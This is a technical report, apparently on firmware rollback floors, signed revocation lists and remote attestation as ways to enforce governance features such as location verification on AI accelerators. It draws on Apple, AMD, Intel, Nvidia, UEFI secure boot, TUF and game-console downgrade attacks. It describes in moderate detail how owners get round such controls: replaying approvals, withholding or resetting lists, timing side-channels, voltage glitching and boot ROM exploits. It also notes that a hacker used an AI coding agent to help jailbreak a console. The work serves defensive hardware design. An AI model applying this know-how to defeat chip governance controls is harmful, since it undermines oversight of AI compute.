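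Apple's first version of the scheme, introduced with the iPhone 3GS in 2009, had no nonce. The request identified the device only by its ECID, which never changes, so an approval remained usable after Apple issued it. *Caching Apple's Signature Server* (saurik, 2009) describes a service that requested approvals while Apple was still granting them and stored them. Users could then direct iTunes to saurik's server, which returned the saved approval. The service had already stored approvals for more than 50,000 phones. Because the signatures were genuine, those phones could still install the old version after Apple stopped signing it.

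Apple added the nonce, a random number the device generates for each installation, with iOS 5 in 2011. A saved approval would not match the next installation's number, so it was useless if the device generated and checked the number correctly. The new approval also covered all the start-up files in one signed block, which saurik estimated cut the number of signatures Apple needed by a factor of 10 to 20.

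The change did not fully protect phones that Apple had already sold. The Next Web (2011) reported that users could still restore versions before iOS 5 with saved approvals. Saurik explains that Apple could not replace the earliest start-up code on those phones, and that this code still accepted the old kind of approval. Mistakes in the new system also left gaps. For example, a saved approval would work again if a phone failed to change its nonce between installations. By 2013, newer devices and software versions had closed most of these gaps.

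A chip designer who copied Apple's system would still need to protect against replay inside the device. According to Apple, the start-up check covers the signature, the software and the ECID, while the nonce protects the exchange with the server. If an accelerator did the same but kept its firmware and approvals in ordinary flash, its owner could restore a saved copy of the flash. The old approval in that copy would pass the start-up check because it would be genuine and name the right chip.

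### How AMD ties the key to the version

In cloud computing, the customer can set another kind of outside minimum. A customer who rents a virtual machine may want to keep data secret from the server's owner. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts the virtual machine's memory and provides an attestation report, which lets the customer check the server's firmware before sending anything confidential. The owner has an incentive to pass that check even if the server is running old firmware with a known vulnerability.

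AMD's earlier technology signed these reports with one fixed key for each chip and recorded the firmware version only as an entry in the report. An attacker who extracted the key through old firmware could sign a report listing any version, as researchers showed in 2019. SEV-SNP replaced the fixed key with one that AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines as unique to one chip running one particular combination of firmware versions.

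The key comes from a chain of hashes, which Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, set out in detail. The chip contains a root secret, *s*₂₅₅. Each step down the chain applies a one-way function *H*, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse:

**s_(v−1) = H(s_v)**

Firmware with SVN *v* therefore receives the root secret after 255 − *v* hashes, which is 253 for SVN 2 and 254 for SVN 1. Release 2 can calculate release 1's secret by hashing its own once more, but release 1 would have to reverse the hash function to get release 2's. The permanent start-up code erases the secrets for higher SVNs before it hands over control, so even someone who takes full control of release 1 should find nothing there that would let them sign as release 2.

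A server has several pieces of firmware with separate SVNs, including the bootloader, the security firmware and the processor's microcode. The chip uses the result of one chain as the starting point for the next, so rolling back any one piece of firmware changes the final signing key.

None of this stops old firmware from running. Shen and Qin report that Milan, AMD's third generation of EPYC server processors, does not block rollback of its bootloader. When AMD fixed a serious flaw in the bootloader, it raised the bootloader's SVN, so the flawed version would still start but receive only an old key.

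The key for older firmware also remains valid. AMD's certificates last seven years and state the versions they cover, so a report from outdated firmware can pass every cryptographic check. The customer has to read the version numbers and reject any that are too low. AMD's scheme makes it hard to lie about the version, but it doesn't set the minimum, so someone else has to.

This arrangement depends entirely on the root secret, which Shen and Qin extracted from Milan processors using software alone. Anyone who has the secret can forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. But the flawed firmware still runs on these chips, so a remote verifier remains exposed to forged reports. A minimum bootloader version enforced on the chip would have stopped the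 researchers from running the flawed firmware their attack started from.

### How Intel issues verdicts

Intel's equivalents are SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Their reports identify the SVN of every component that security depends on, down to the processor's microcode (Intel, 2021). Intel publishes signed reference data that verifiers can use to convert these SVNs into a verdict such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". When Intel fixes a vulnerability, it publishes new data, and servers without the fix then receive the lower verdict.

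Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a round of TDX fixes that began on 10 February 2026. A verifier who asked for the "early" data could apply the new standard that day. The default data won't change until 10 February 2027, so until then a server without the fixes can still pass as current with a verifier who uses the default.

Intel says an immediate change could deny service to a large share of users whose machines have not yet been updated. Installing the fixes can take time even for a willing operator. Some fixes need only a software update on a running machine, but others require new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer and a restart.

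Each verifier can also set its own rule, so two customers can examine the same server on the same day and reach different decisions. Intel's *Platform TCB* gives sample policies that require a minimum patch date or reject servers affected by particular vulnerabilities. Another sample policy accepts an outdated server for seven months after the date of its patch level, so a server with a patch level dated 10 February would pass until 10 September.

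A regulator who used such a system for AI chips would also have to choose a grace period. Twelve months would be generous for hardware with a useful life of around three years, because an owner could run firmware with a known way around the rule for a third of that time and still pass.

Phones have a similar outside check alongside the local rollback index. Google's Play Integrity service tells an app's operator whether a phone appears trustworthy, and its strongest verdict requires a security patch from the previous 12 months, according to the German interior ministry's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*. A bank could refuse to serve a phone without that verdict, but the phone would still start and run everything else.

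### What an offline owner can do

A local floor stops old code from running, while a remote minimum lets it run but withholds something the owner wants, such as a customer's data or an app's services. The difference matters most when the owner disconnects the chip. The attestation row in the table applies to a chip with no local floor.

| Where the minimum is enforced | Owner never installs the update | Owner installs it, disconnects and tries to go back |
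|---|---|---|
| Floor in fuses, raised automatically | Old release keeps running | Old release does not start |
| Floor in fuses, raised on command | Old release keeps running | Old release starts if the command never arrived |
| Apple's approvals | Installed version keeps running | Reinstalling the old version needs a new approval |
| AMD or Intel attestation | Old release keeps running | Old release starts but cannot pass as current |

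No method in the middle column works against an owner who refuses the update from the beginning. A remote minimum at least puts that owner at a disadvantage, because a verifier can raise it for every chip at once, including chips that have never installed an update, while a local floor rises only on chips that receive the raise.

How much the disadvantage matters depends on what the owner does with the chip. A cloud company that sells confidential computing has a strong reason to update, because it will lose business if its servers fail attestation. Someone training a model on smuggled accelerators in a private data centre has no customers who require attestation. The chips can do all the calculations without contacting anyone, and an "OutOfDate" result has no effect on the owner if nobody asks for a report.

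A usage licence would help enforce a remotely set minimum version. If a chip halts when its licence expires, the licensing server can withhold renewal until the chip reports acceptable firmware, and an owner who stays offline eventually has an idle chip. But if the owner can reinstall a release from before licensing existed, the chip can run without a licence and the server can no longer enforce its minimum. The remote minimum therefore depends on a minimum enforced on the chip itself, which blocks releases that lack the licensing code.

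## Signed revocation lists

A floor blocks every release below it, whether or not that release has a flaw. Suppose the bug that let owners switch off location verification in the six-release example had existed only in release 3. Releases 2, 3 and 4 all carry SVN 2, so no floor can block release 3 and keep the other two. A signed revocation list can name release 3 alone. The chip checks each image against the list before starting it, so it refuses release 3 and still runs releases 2 and 4.

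An entry in a revocation list can identify a firmware image by its hash, which blocks only that file. It can also identify a version or a signing key. If a key is revoked, the device refuses everything signed with it. This blocks firmware forged with a stolen key, which a minimum-version floor can't do, but the designer then has to re-sign the good releases with another key that the device trusts.

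### How a PC refuses a boot loader

PCs and many servers use a signed revocation list. Their start-up firmware follows the UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) standard, and its secure boot checks the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. The firmware keeps one database of certificates and hashes it trusts (db) and another of those it must refuse (dbx). A certificate here is a signed file that contains a public key. A third store, the KEK (Key Exchange Key), identifies who may change the two databases. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, Microsoft and the PC's manufacturer both manage certificates in db, while Microsoft supplies the revocations in dbx.

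A revocation takes effect in four steps:

1. Microsoft collects the new entries and signs them with a key that the PC's KEK store recognises.
2. A Windows update delivers the signed file. On Linux, a tool called fwupd can do the same.
3. The operating system passes the file to the firmware, which checks the signature and adds the entries to dbx.
4. At the next start, the firmware looks for the boot loader's hash in dbx, along with the certificate behind its signature.

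The boot loader starts only if its signature is valid and unrevoked and its hash is not in dbx, as Linington explains in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot*. In *Inner Workings of UEFI Secure Boot Signature Revocation List (DBX) Updates*, auscitte investigated an Ubuntu Linux disc that would no longer start and found its boot loader's hash in dbx. The suspected source of the entry was a Windows update.

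### Running out of room

Blocking one file at a time works badly when many companies have signed many versions of the same program. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a vulnerability in GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux systems use. According to *SBAT.md*, shim's design document for a newer revocation method, blocking the vulnerable software on ordinary 64-bit PCs took 3 certificates and 150 image hashes, which used 10 kB of the 32 kB that PCs typically have for revocations. With earlier entries included, the revocation list (dbx) could reach almost 15 kB, nearly half the space.

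The list has grown from 9 Microsoft hashes in a version dated 2010 to 77 in 2016, 190 in July 2020 and 371 in May 2023, according to fwupd's *Plugin* documentation. Each hash takes 48 bytes, 32 for the hash and 16 to identify who added it, so 371 of them take up nearly 18 kB. The developers of iPXE, a program for starting computers over a network, put the limit at a "single-digit number of revocation events" for all signed software.

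Revoking certificates instead would save space but block too much. Microsoft's certificates also cover third-party drivers and the start-up code on add-in cards, and even the narrower certificates generally cover a full year of images. Revoking a certificate because of a flaw in another vendor's boot loader might stop a PC from using its graphics card.

Only new machines will get more memory. Linington reports that Microsoft's November 2026 guidance for future PCs requires at least 256 KB for the variables that Windows and secure boot use. Part of that will go to quantum-resistant signatures, which are much larger than today's. Microsoft also asks manufacturers to support listing a certificate by its hash instead of storing the whole certificate.

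### SBAT

The shim developers and Microsoft created Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) to save space on existing PCs. Shim is a small boot loader, signed by Microsoft, that checks the rest of a Linux system's start-up software. Under SBAT, each component's signed file contains a name and a generation number, and the PC stores a short list of the lowest generation allowed for each name. When someone finds a serious bug in GRUB, for example, its developers fix it and raise the generation from 3 to 4, and an update changes "grub,3" to "grub,4" in the stored list. That single edit blocks every older GRUB build that carries a generation number, regardless of who signed it.

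An example list in the SBAT document takes 35 bytes to cover the list format, shim, GRUB and an extra rule for one Linux distribution. Revoking the GRUB versions affected by the next bug would change one digit without lengthening the list.

A company can also have its own number when it makes a mistake that nobody else made. The document describes a fictional Vendor C that merges a GRUB fix incorrectly and ships a vulnerable build:

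| Event | Minimum for all GRUB builds | Extra minimum for Vendor C's builds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first bug | 3 | None |
| Everyone fixes the first bug | 4 | None |
| Vendor C corrects its faulty merge | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone fixes a later bug | 5 | None |

The extra rule can be dropped from the last row because Vendor C's faulty build has GRUB generation 4 and already fails the general minimum. Vendor C must still keep its own number in its builds and never reset it, because some PCs will have the older list.

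SBAT is a signed list of minimum generation numbers, one for each named component. This makes it less precise, because it can't refuse generation 3 of a component while allowing generation 2. It also depends on shim to check these minimums. Copies of shim from before SBAT don't perform the check, so dbx still has to block them.

Software without a generation number has to be blocked another way. The Linux kernel had no generation number when the developers introduced SBAT, so the only way to block a bad kernel was to revoke the key that signed it. They proposed putting each company's signing certificates in small separate files, each with a generation number. Raising the minimum generation number for a file revokes the keys in it and uses almost no space in dbx.

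### BlackLotus

BlackLotus is a bootkit, a malicious program that loads before the operating system and can control how it starts. It got past secure boot by exploiting a flaw in Windows Boot Manager, Microsoft's boot loader. A patch puts a corrected boot manager on the disk, but the vulnerable versions still have valid signatures, so an attacker can copy one back. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) acknowledges that fixing the bypass requires revoking boot managers. The attacker needs administrator rights or physical access, and an accelerator's owner has both.

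Microsoft released the revocation in stages and left it switched off by default:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 9 May 2023 | First protections, which administrators had to enable by hand |
| 11 July 2023 | Simpler steps for enabling them |
| 9 April 2024 | New method that revokes a certificate, for testing |
| 9 July 2024 | General deployment begins, with an SVN for the boot manager |
| Not announced | Enforcement on all capable PCs, with no way to opt out |

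In April 2024, Microsoft decided to revoke the 2011 certificate that had signed every earlier Windows boot manager. It considered this more reliable than listing the vulnerable boot managers individually, as it had been trying to do. The SBAT document had called this kind of revocation impractical.

A PC must first trust Microsoft's 2023 certificate, then install a boot manager signed with it, and only then add the 2011 certificate to dbx. If the 2011 certificate were added first, the firmware would refuse to run the boot manager already on the disk. Microsoft built the updates so that administrators can't apply them out of order.

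The final step writes a minimum SVN to the firmware. When the new boot manager starts, it checks its own SVN against this minimum. Older boot managers lack this check, so the minimum does not protect against them until the PC has revoked their certificate.

Revocation can leave machines unable to start even when its steps are done in the right order. Old installation discs and recovery drives stop working because they contain the revoked boot manager. Some firmware fails to update its databases. Microsoft warned that certain VMware virtual machines would not start afterwards, and it blocked the change on some HP and Qualcomm-based computers until their firmware was fixed. It advised companies to test one machine of each type first. Reformatting the disk does not undo the revocation once a PC has applied it.

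Microsoft promised not to begin enforcement before January 2026 and to give at least six months' notice. It still had not set a date in August 2026, so if it keeps its promise, enforcement cannot begin before February 2027. The rollout has already taken longer than the useful life of a typical AI accelerator.

Microsoft (2026) gave the expiry dates of the 2011 certificates as 24 June for the one that authorises database changes, 27 June for the one covering third-party software and 19 October for the one used to sign the old Windows boot managers. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, confirmed in late October that all of them had expired and that PCs without the 2023 replacements still start.

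Expiry is therefore much weaker than revocation. PCs that missed the 2023 replacement certificates still run their old boot managers and install ordinary Windows updates, but they can no longer receive boot manager fixes or new entries in the dbx, the list of forbidden software. Owners can still install the certificates and catch up.

### Withholding, restoring and resetting a list

An owner who wants to keep using a revoked release can attack the list instead of the firmware, most easily by withholding it. If a chip has received no new list for six months, it cannot detect whether the designer issued none or the owner blocked them all. A floor in fuses rises when the chip runs new firmware, but an owner can install new firmware without passing on a separate list. For example, the owner could install release 4 for its faster memory access and never pass on the list that revokes release 3.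 To prevent this, a designer can build the current list into each release. The SBAT document describes this approach for shim, which carries a copy of the minimum generations.

An attacker can also restore an old list, which still has a genuine signature. Microsoft's dbx updates only add entries, so resending an old one removes nothing. A new version of SBAT's list, however, replaces the old one, so the firmware accepts only a list with a later signed timestamp than the one it has. This protects against someone who uses the normal update command, but an owner who rewrites the flash memory directly can still restore the old list and its timestamp together, unless the chip ties the list to a fuse counter as described earlier.

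Resetting the store is often even easier, because manufacturers provide a menu option for it. Microsoft instructs owners of a PC that won't start to turn secure boot off and restore its keys to the factory defaults, which undoes the revocation. If the factory settings lack the 2023 certificate, the PC will then start the old boot manager but not the new one, until the owner adds the certificate again with a repair tool.

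That reset helps ordinary PC owners recover from a failed update, but on an accelerator it would restore release 3 just as easily. A designer could leave out the reset or make it preserve the list, but then a faulty entry could disable chips with no way to fix them locally.

### Version numbers, expiry dates and timestamps

Software distributors have worked for years on the problem of withheld and outdated files. The Update Framework (TUF), begun in late 2009, is an open specification for secure software updates. TUF calls withholding an indefinite freeze attack, in which someone keeps sending a device the same old files so that the device does not detect that newer ones exist. Its protections would suit a revocation list, which is also a signed file that a device has to keep current.

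TUF divides the signing work among several keys. Root keys, which stay offline, certify the other keys. A targets key signs a list of hashes of the files that devices may install, and a snapshot key signs the current version number of each such list. A timestamp key signs a small statement that identifies the latest snapshot. An automated process re-signs this statement frequently, even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these repeated signatures heartbeats and describes them as the most controversial part of the design because they address such a narrow threat.

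An updating device records the time and then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in turn. It checks each file's signature and rejects any file that has a lower version number than the copy it already has or that has expired. The version check prevents the return of an old list, and the expiry check limits how long anyone can withhold a new one.

Suppose a chip designer signs a new timestamp every day, each valid for seven days, and revokes release 3 on a Monday. An owner who saved Sunday's timestamp can keep presenting it to the chip until the following Sunday. After that, the chip has no valid timestamp showing that its list is current. A shorter validity period would shorten this delay but leave less time to repair a broken server or network connection.

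A user described such a failure in a bug report for the website software Joomla (2025). The user wrote in June 2026 that a site had rejected a legitimate update because the timestamp file had expired that day, and the problem had disappeared three days later. A website can wait for an update, but a data centre whose accelerators all stopped for that long would lose three days of work.

The Update Framework (TUF) assumes an attacker between the device and the update server. Its *Security* page explains that a device may be unable to update during an attack but should recognise that it could be missing something. TUF doesn't require the device to stop working. A warning is enough for an owner who wants updates, but against an unwilling owner, the chip would have to slow down or halt when its revocation list expired, and the list would then work much like a usage licence.

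TUF can also replace stolen keys. A new root file lists the keys that are now valid, and it needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. Each root file must have a version number exactly one higher than the last. A device that has been offline for years can therefore download every missing file in order and check each one using the keys it already trusts.

An attacker who steals signing keys can exploit version numbers by issuing a file with an enormous one, which makes devices reject every genuine file as too old. TUF recovers by replacing the affected keys and having devices delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, but a chip could not erase a false number it had burned into fuses.

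### Who controls the clock

An expiry date works only if the device checks it against a reliable clock. If an accelerator takes the time from its server, the owner can set the server's clock back and keep an old list valid indefinitely. The 2011 certificates on PCs are an extreme case because the firmware still starts software signed with them, even though their expiry dates have passed.

A strict check can also stop honest users from updating. *RFC-0134* (2021), a design decision for Google's Fuchsia operating system, describes this problem with the certificates that identify update servers. A Fuchsia device that doesn't know the time uses roughly the date its software was built. If a server's certificate is newer than that date, the device treats it as not yet valid and rejects the update. A device with broken time synchronisation might never update again.

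The developers let updates proceed without an accurate clock. Devices accept certificates whose start date appears to be in the future, as well as expired ones that were still valid at the substitute date. The developers considered this safe enough because a device also verifies the software and has rollback protection, so neither a forged system nor an old signed one would start.

A governance list can't rely on that, since its purpose is to block releases that the floor allows. The chip could get signed replies from a time server, with a nonce in each request to prevent replay. Between replies, it could count its own running time and halt after, say, 200 hours without contact. It wouldn't need a battery or a calendar, but it would have to save the count where a restart couldn't erase it. Storing an unused chip for a year would give its owner no extra hours of computing.

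### Nvidia's online check

Nvidia makes a comparable decision on its own servers, for customers who use attestation. A verifier compares the measurements that a graphics processor (GPU) reports with reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files of expected measurements that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia generates these files when it builds each driver and each version of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. Examples on a wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, include separate manifests for individual driver and firmware versions.

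The verifier also has to check whether a manifest's certificate has been revoked. It sends the certificate's identity to an online status service, which Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes. The service returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which is valid for a stated period. The request can include a nonce.

Nvidia can also mark a certificate as on hold, which under the usual certificate rules means a revocation the issuer may later lift. The attestation result then includes a warning, as Nvidia's *GPU Claims* shows, and a customer can refuse to use the GPU because of it. If the certificate for a firmware or driver manifest has expired or become invalid, verification fails with an error, and the fix in Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* is to install a newer version.

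Nvidia can reject a single chip in much the same way. Each GPU has its own chain of certificates, and if Nvidia revokes a certificate in that chain, it advises the user to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. In the worked case, the designer could revoke the manifest for release 3 everywhere, or the certificate of one accelerator whose private key had leaked.

As with AMD's and Intel's reports, none of this stops the GPU itself from working. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that a verifier run locally still depends on the company's manifest and status services. For sites without an internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local server that stores copies of the data from both services. If the site's owner runs that server, withholding becomes possible again, because a saved "good" answer may hide a later revocation until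 that answer expires.

### Lists and counters compared

| | Counter in fuses | List stored on the device | Online status check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can refuse | Every release below a number | One image, version or key | One version or one chip |
| Storage on the device | At least one fuse per raise | 48 bytes per image hash in dbx, a few bytes per component in SBAT | None for the list itself |
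| Can the designer reverse it? | No | Yes, if a new list may remove entries | Yes |
| How an unwilling owner avoids it | Never installs the release that raises it | Also withholds the list, restores an old one or resets the store | Skips the check or ignores the result |

For the first release with location verification, a version floor works better than a revocation list. The designer wants to block every earlier release permanently, and one fuse can do that even if there are 50 of them. A list would have to include every earlier signed build, and a single omission would let owners remove the feature.

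A revocation list is more useful later, when several releases have the feature and one of them turns out to be faulty. Blocking only that release lets customers keep a version they have already tested, and the designer can withdraw the entry if it was a mistake. But the chip needs both protected storage for the list's version number and a rule for what happens when no new list arrives, or the owner can decide whether the revocation applies.

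## Game consoles: the longest test against hostile owners

Console makers have decades of experience with customers who attack their own devices, usually to play copied games or run unapproved software. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a Microsoft talk about the Xbox, Chen (2019) said that hackers had beaten the copy protection of every earlier console since the first Atari. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which covers another of Chen's talks, compares the job to building a shelter on hostile territory.

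The Xbox 360 and the Nintendo Switch used fuse counters to stop owners from going back to old software. Hobbyists bypassed both counters without restoring any fuses.

### The Xbox 360's two counters

The Xbox 360's processor has 768 fuse bits in 12 rows of 64, according to *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets* on Free60, a wiki for people who run their own software on the console. Four of the rows hold a secret key unique to each console. The last five form a version counter, which Free60 calls the lockdown counter. Each update burns four bits together, so the counter has room for 80 updates.

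Another row counts versions of the loader, the first replaceable program that runs at start-up. Microsoft raised this counter much less often.

The system software carries its own copy of the main count, and the console stops if that copy doesn't match the fuses. Only the console's secret key protects this copy, not Microsoft's signature, so an owner who learns the key can change the copy to match the fuses and start older software. Microsoft's signature does cover the loader's version number, so only Microsoft can change it.

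Microsoft originally planned to burn fuses only when an update fixed a critical vulnerability, much as a designer would raise an SVN. It later decided to burn them with every update, which was feasible because there was room for 80 updates. As a result, owners could no longer roll back even a routine release.

### The flaw that Microsoft had to lock out

Microsoft first needed the counter in January 2007, after an anonymous hacker found a flaw in the hypervisor, a small program that has full control of the console and allows only signed code to run. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) explains that the hypervisor checked only half of a number it received from games. By manipulating a game, an attacker could use the unchecked half to make the hypervisor run unsigned code.

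The flaw first appeared in version 4532 of the kernel, the core of the system software, on 31 October 2006. Anonymous Hacker had a working attack 16 days later. Microsoft received the full details on 3 January 2007 and released a fix on 9 January.

Only two kernel versions had the flaw, and together they had been current for ten weeks. But both still had valid signatures, so Microsoft burned fuses as consoles updated to later versions, to prevent owners from reinstalling the flawed ones.

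Anonymous Hacker's advisory recommended that owners who wanted to keep the flaw remove a small part from the circuit board, because the console could not burn fuses without it. A contributor quoted in Free60's *Timing Attack* pointed out that the console checks whether the fuse has burned, so it might not start after the next update. The owner could restore a saved copy of the old software but could not run the new software while keeping the old count, which is how a counter should respond when an owner blocks a burn.

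### How a comparison leaked the answer

Hobbyists found a way to downgrade the Xbox 360's firmware within eight months. Engadget's *eFuse blown, 360 homebrew now possible* (2007) reported the first successful downgrade on 24 August and said that the hobbyists had "flashed" one of the processor's fuses. Free60's more detailed account shows that they changed the number that the console compared with the fuses and left the fuses themselves unchanged.

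The group started from kernel 1888, an early base version to which later updates applied their changes. Microsoft had not raised the loader's counter, so the console still accepted the loader from that version. They changed the version number stored with the loader to match the burned fuses. A 16-byte code calculated with the console's secret key protected that number, and they did not have the key.

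Guessing 16 bytes all at once is hopeless, since there are 256^16 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. However, the old loader compared the submitted code with the correct one a byte at a time, and a correct byte changed how long the comparison took by about 2.2 milliseconds. The hobbyists could therefore find the first byte by trying up to 256 values and measuring the delay, then go on to the second. That reduced the maximum number of guesses to

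**16 × 256 = 4,096**

with an average of half that. Each guess took about two seconds, so the average search should take 68 minutes. Free60 gives the usual time as about 70.

Once the old kernel was running, the owner could install one of the two flawed versions and use the hypervisor bug to read the console's secret key. With that key, the owner could move to the newest software and back whenever they liked, so the slow part was needed only once per console. It still required extra electronics and had to be done on every console, because each had a different key.

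A comparison that takes the same time for every input would have prevented this attack. But Microsoft could not correct a loader it had already signed and shipped. It could only stop consoles from accepting that loader, and its autumn 2007 update neither changed the loader nor raised the loader's counter. New consoles of the Falcon revision shipped with a corrected comparison.

A later update raised the loader's counter on existing consoles. According to Free60, nobody could undo this, even with the console's secret key, because Microsoft's signature covered the loader's version number. Owners with that key could edit the other version number but not this one, which is good evidence for signing the number along with the code.

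### Later fault attacks on the Xbox 360

The next attacks disturbed the processor during a check. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* describes how a researcher called GliGli sent the processor a reset signal too short to restart it. If the signal arrived while the processor was checking the next piece of start-up code, it could wrongly accept modified software.

Another method, R-JTAG, directed the disturbance at the fuse check. When it worked, the console started a loader that Microsoft had blocked. The fuses still held the right count, but the processor had skipped the step that used it.

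For almost six years the main method was unreliable, and owners sometimes waited several minutes for a successful start. Hobbyists then found better ways to slow the processor before the disturbance, by a factor of 128 on older models and 640 on slimmer ones. This let the slimmer consoles start almost instantly.

The hobbyists also eliminated the need for a modchip, the added circuit that produced the disturbance. The console already had a separate controller for its power supply and fans, and this controller was connected to the processor's reset line. The console didn't check a signature on the controller's firmware, so the hobbyists reprogrammed it to produce the disturbance instead. Accelerator boards have similar supporting controllers, and a designer who signs only the main firmware could leave the owner able to use them in the same way.

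### The Switch's fuse count

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017, using Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor. Every version of its system software expects a particular number of burned fuses. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a page on a wiki about the console's internals, lists them:

| System version | Burned fuses expected |
|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 1 |
| 2.0.0 to 2.3.0 | 2 |
| 3.0.0 | 3 |
| 3.0.1 to 3.0.2 | 4 |
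| 7.0.0 to 8.0.1 | 9 |
| 8.1.0 | 10 |
| 17.0.0 to 18.1.0 | 19 |

If too many fuses have burned, the console stops immediately. For example, a console that has run version 8.1.0 has ten burned fuses. If its owner reinstalls 8.0.1, the console will not start because that version's expected count is nine. If too few have burned, the console burns the missing ones, restarts and checks the count again before continuing.

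JonLuca (2018), in *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses*, puts the limit at 32 fuses, so version 18.1.0 left 13 unused. On Nintendo's development consoles, the expected number of blown fuses stays at one for every listed version from 3.0.0 onwards, which lets developers switch between those versions. If an accelerator designer made engineering samples that could switch firmware versions as freely, smugglers would have good reason to look for them.

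Nintendo put the Switch's rollback check in the first bootloader, which it replaces with each update, rather than in the permanent start-up code. An old bootloader is therefore blocked only if its own code checks whether it is too old to run. This works on the Switch because Nintendo included the check from version 1.0.0, but an accelerator's first release might lack it.

### The flaw underneath the Switch's counter

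The Switch's counter became irrelevant on early consoles about 13 months after launch. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* described a flaw in the Tegra's boot ROM, the permanent code that runs first. The chip's recovery mode accepts commands over USB, and for one kind of request, the connected computer could set how much data the boot ROM copied. An oversized copy overwrote the memory that determined what the chip would run next.

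The attacker's code then ran before the chip had locked away its secrets and before the bootloader had counted any fuses. It could load whatever system software the owner wanted, so a fuse count of 10 or 19 made no difference. It could also read keys stored in the fuses. On an accelerator, those keys might include the private key for attestation.

Temkin had planned to publish the attack by 15 June 2018, or earlier if another group released it first, because one group was already advertising a product. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported the release of working code on 23 April. JonLuca estimated that about 15 million consoles were exposed. The same code worked on every affected Switch through its USB port, whereas the Xbox 360 downgrade required an hour of measurements on each console.

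The boot ROM in Nvidia's chip could be corrected, but only in the factory. The manufacturer could burn small patches into fuses before burning a final one that prevented further changes. Temkin, quoted by Kotaku Australia, defended this restriction because if patches were possible after sale, someone with a powerful enough attack could write their own to get around secure boot. The restriction also meant that affected consoles would stay vulnerable for life. MITRE's *TID-220*, a catalogue entry on start-up code that nobody can patch, uses the Switch as an example and warns that owners may have to replace such devices.

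Nintendo changed the hardware instead. Switchbrew identifies two batches of patched consoles with the original type of processor. The second included a boot ROM patch that limited the oversized request to 255 bytes. A newer version of the chip, called Mariko, also fixed the vulnerability. According to JonLuca's updated account, consoles bought after about August 2018 were likely to be protected.

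The fuse count mattered again on those newer consoles, which lacked the boot ROM flaw. According to the same account, many of those running version 8.0.1 or earlier would probably become hackable by other means. Once an owner installed 8.1.0, the tenth fuse prevented a return to 8.0.1, so owners who wanted to be able to hack their consoles later had to avoid the update.

### The Xbox One and newer cases

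Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in November 2013, to withstand physical attacks by its owner. Chen explained that the design treated all data from flash storage, the hard drive and even working memory as untrustworthy. According to the abstract of researcher Markus Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft could replace every layer of software above the boot ROM. The encryption keys also changed between versions, so an attacker who broke one version could not automatically decrypt later ones.

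Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM in 2026, about 12 years after the console's release. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that the code had only about 19 KB of instructions and that Microsoft had reviewed it heavily. Random delays made an attack difficult to time. Gaasedelen worked out what the chip was doing from tiny changes in power consumption and other signals, and briefly disturbed its power supply twice during a single startup. The first disturbance kept the chip from turning on its memory protection, and the second diverted it to code Gaasedelen had supplied.

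Each disturbance succeeded about 1% of the time, so both succeeded in about one attempt in 10,000. At one attempt a second, a success would take nearly three hours on average. Finding suitable settings had taken millions of attempts. The attack gives the attacker control before the chip checks any signatures, and Microsoft can't patch it.

The attack works only on the original 2013 Xbox One. Kotaku (2026) reports that the owner has to solder a microcontroller to the circuit board and remove some capacitors, and that no one has yet broken the later One S and One X. According to *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), Microsoft had added protection against this kind of attack to the One X.

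The twelve years it took to break the Xbox One may exaggerate the strength of its design, because fewer people may have wanted to break it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* (2026), most of the console's games are also available on PCs, often in better versions. But the PlayStation 4, released around the same time, was widely considered broken by 2016, so the Xbox One's defences probably account for much of the difference.

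On 31 December 2025, someone published what appeared to be the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. According to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, Sony can replace them only in newly made chips. The keys could help people decrypt and study the bootloader, but Notebookcheck reported that they did not immediately let owners run unapproved software.

In the newest case, a hacker used a software attack to break into the Switch 2 with help from OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, as Harper (2026) reported on 22 October in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*. Nintendo had closed the hole by 10 November, according to Walker (2026) in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*. Such a fix lasts only if owners cannot reinstall the older firmware.

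### What failed, and how much work it took

These attacks changed the number that the fuse counter was compared with, made the processor skip a check, or took control before the check began, but none of them lowered the counter itself.

| Attack | What the attacker got around | Work on each console |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 timing attack | Protection of the image's version number | About 70 minutes with extra electronics, once |
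| Xbox 360 R-JTAG | The fuse check | Added hardware to disturb the processor |
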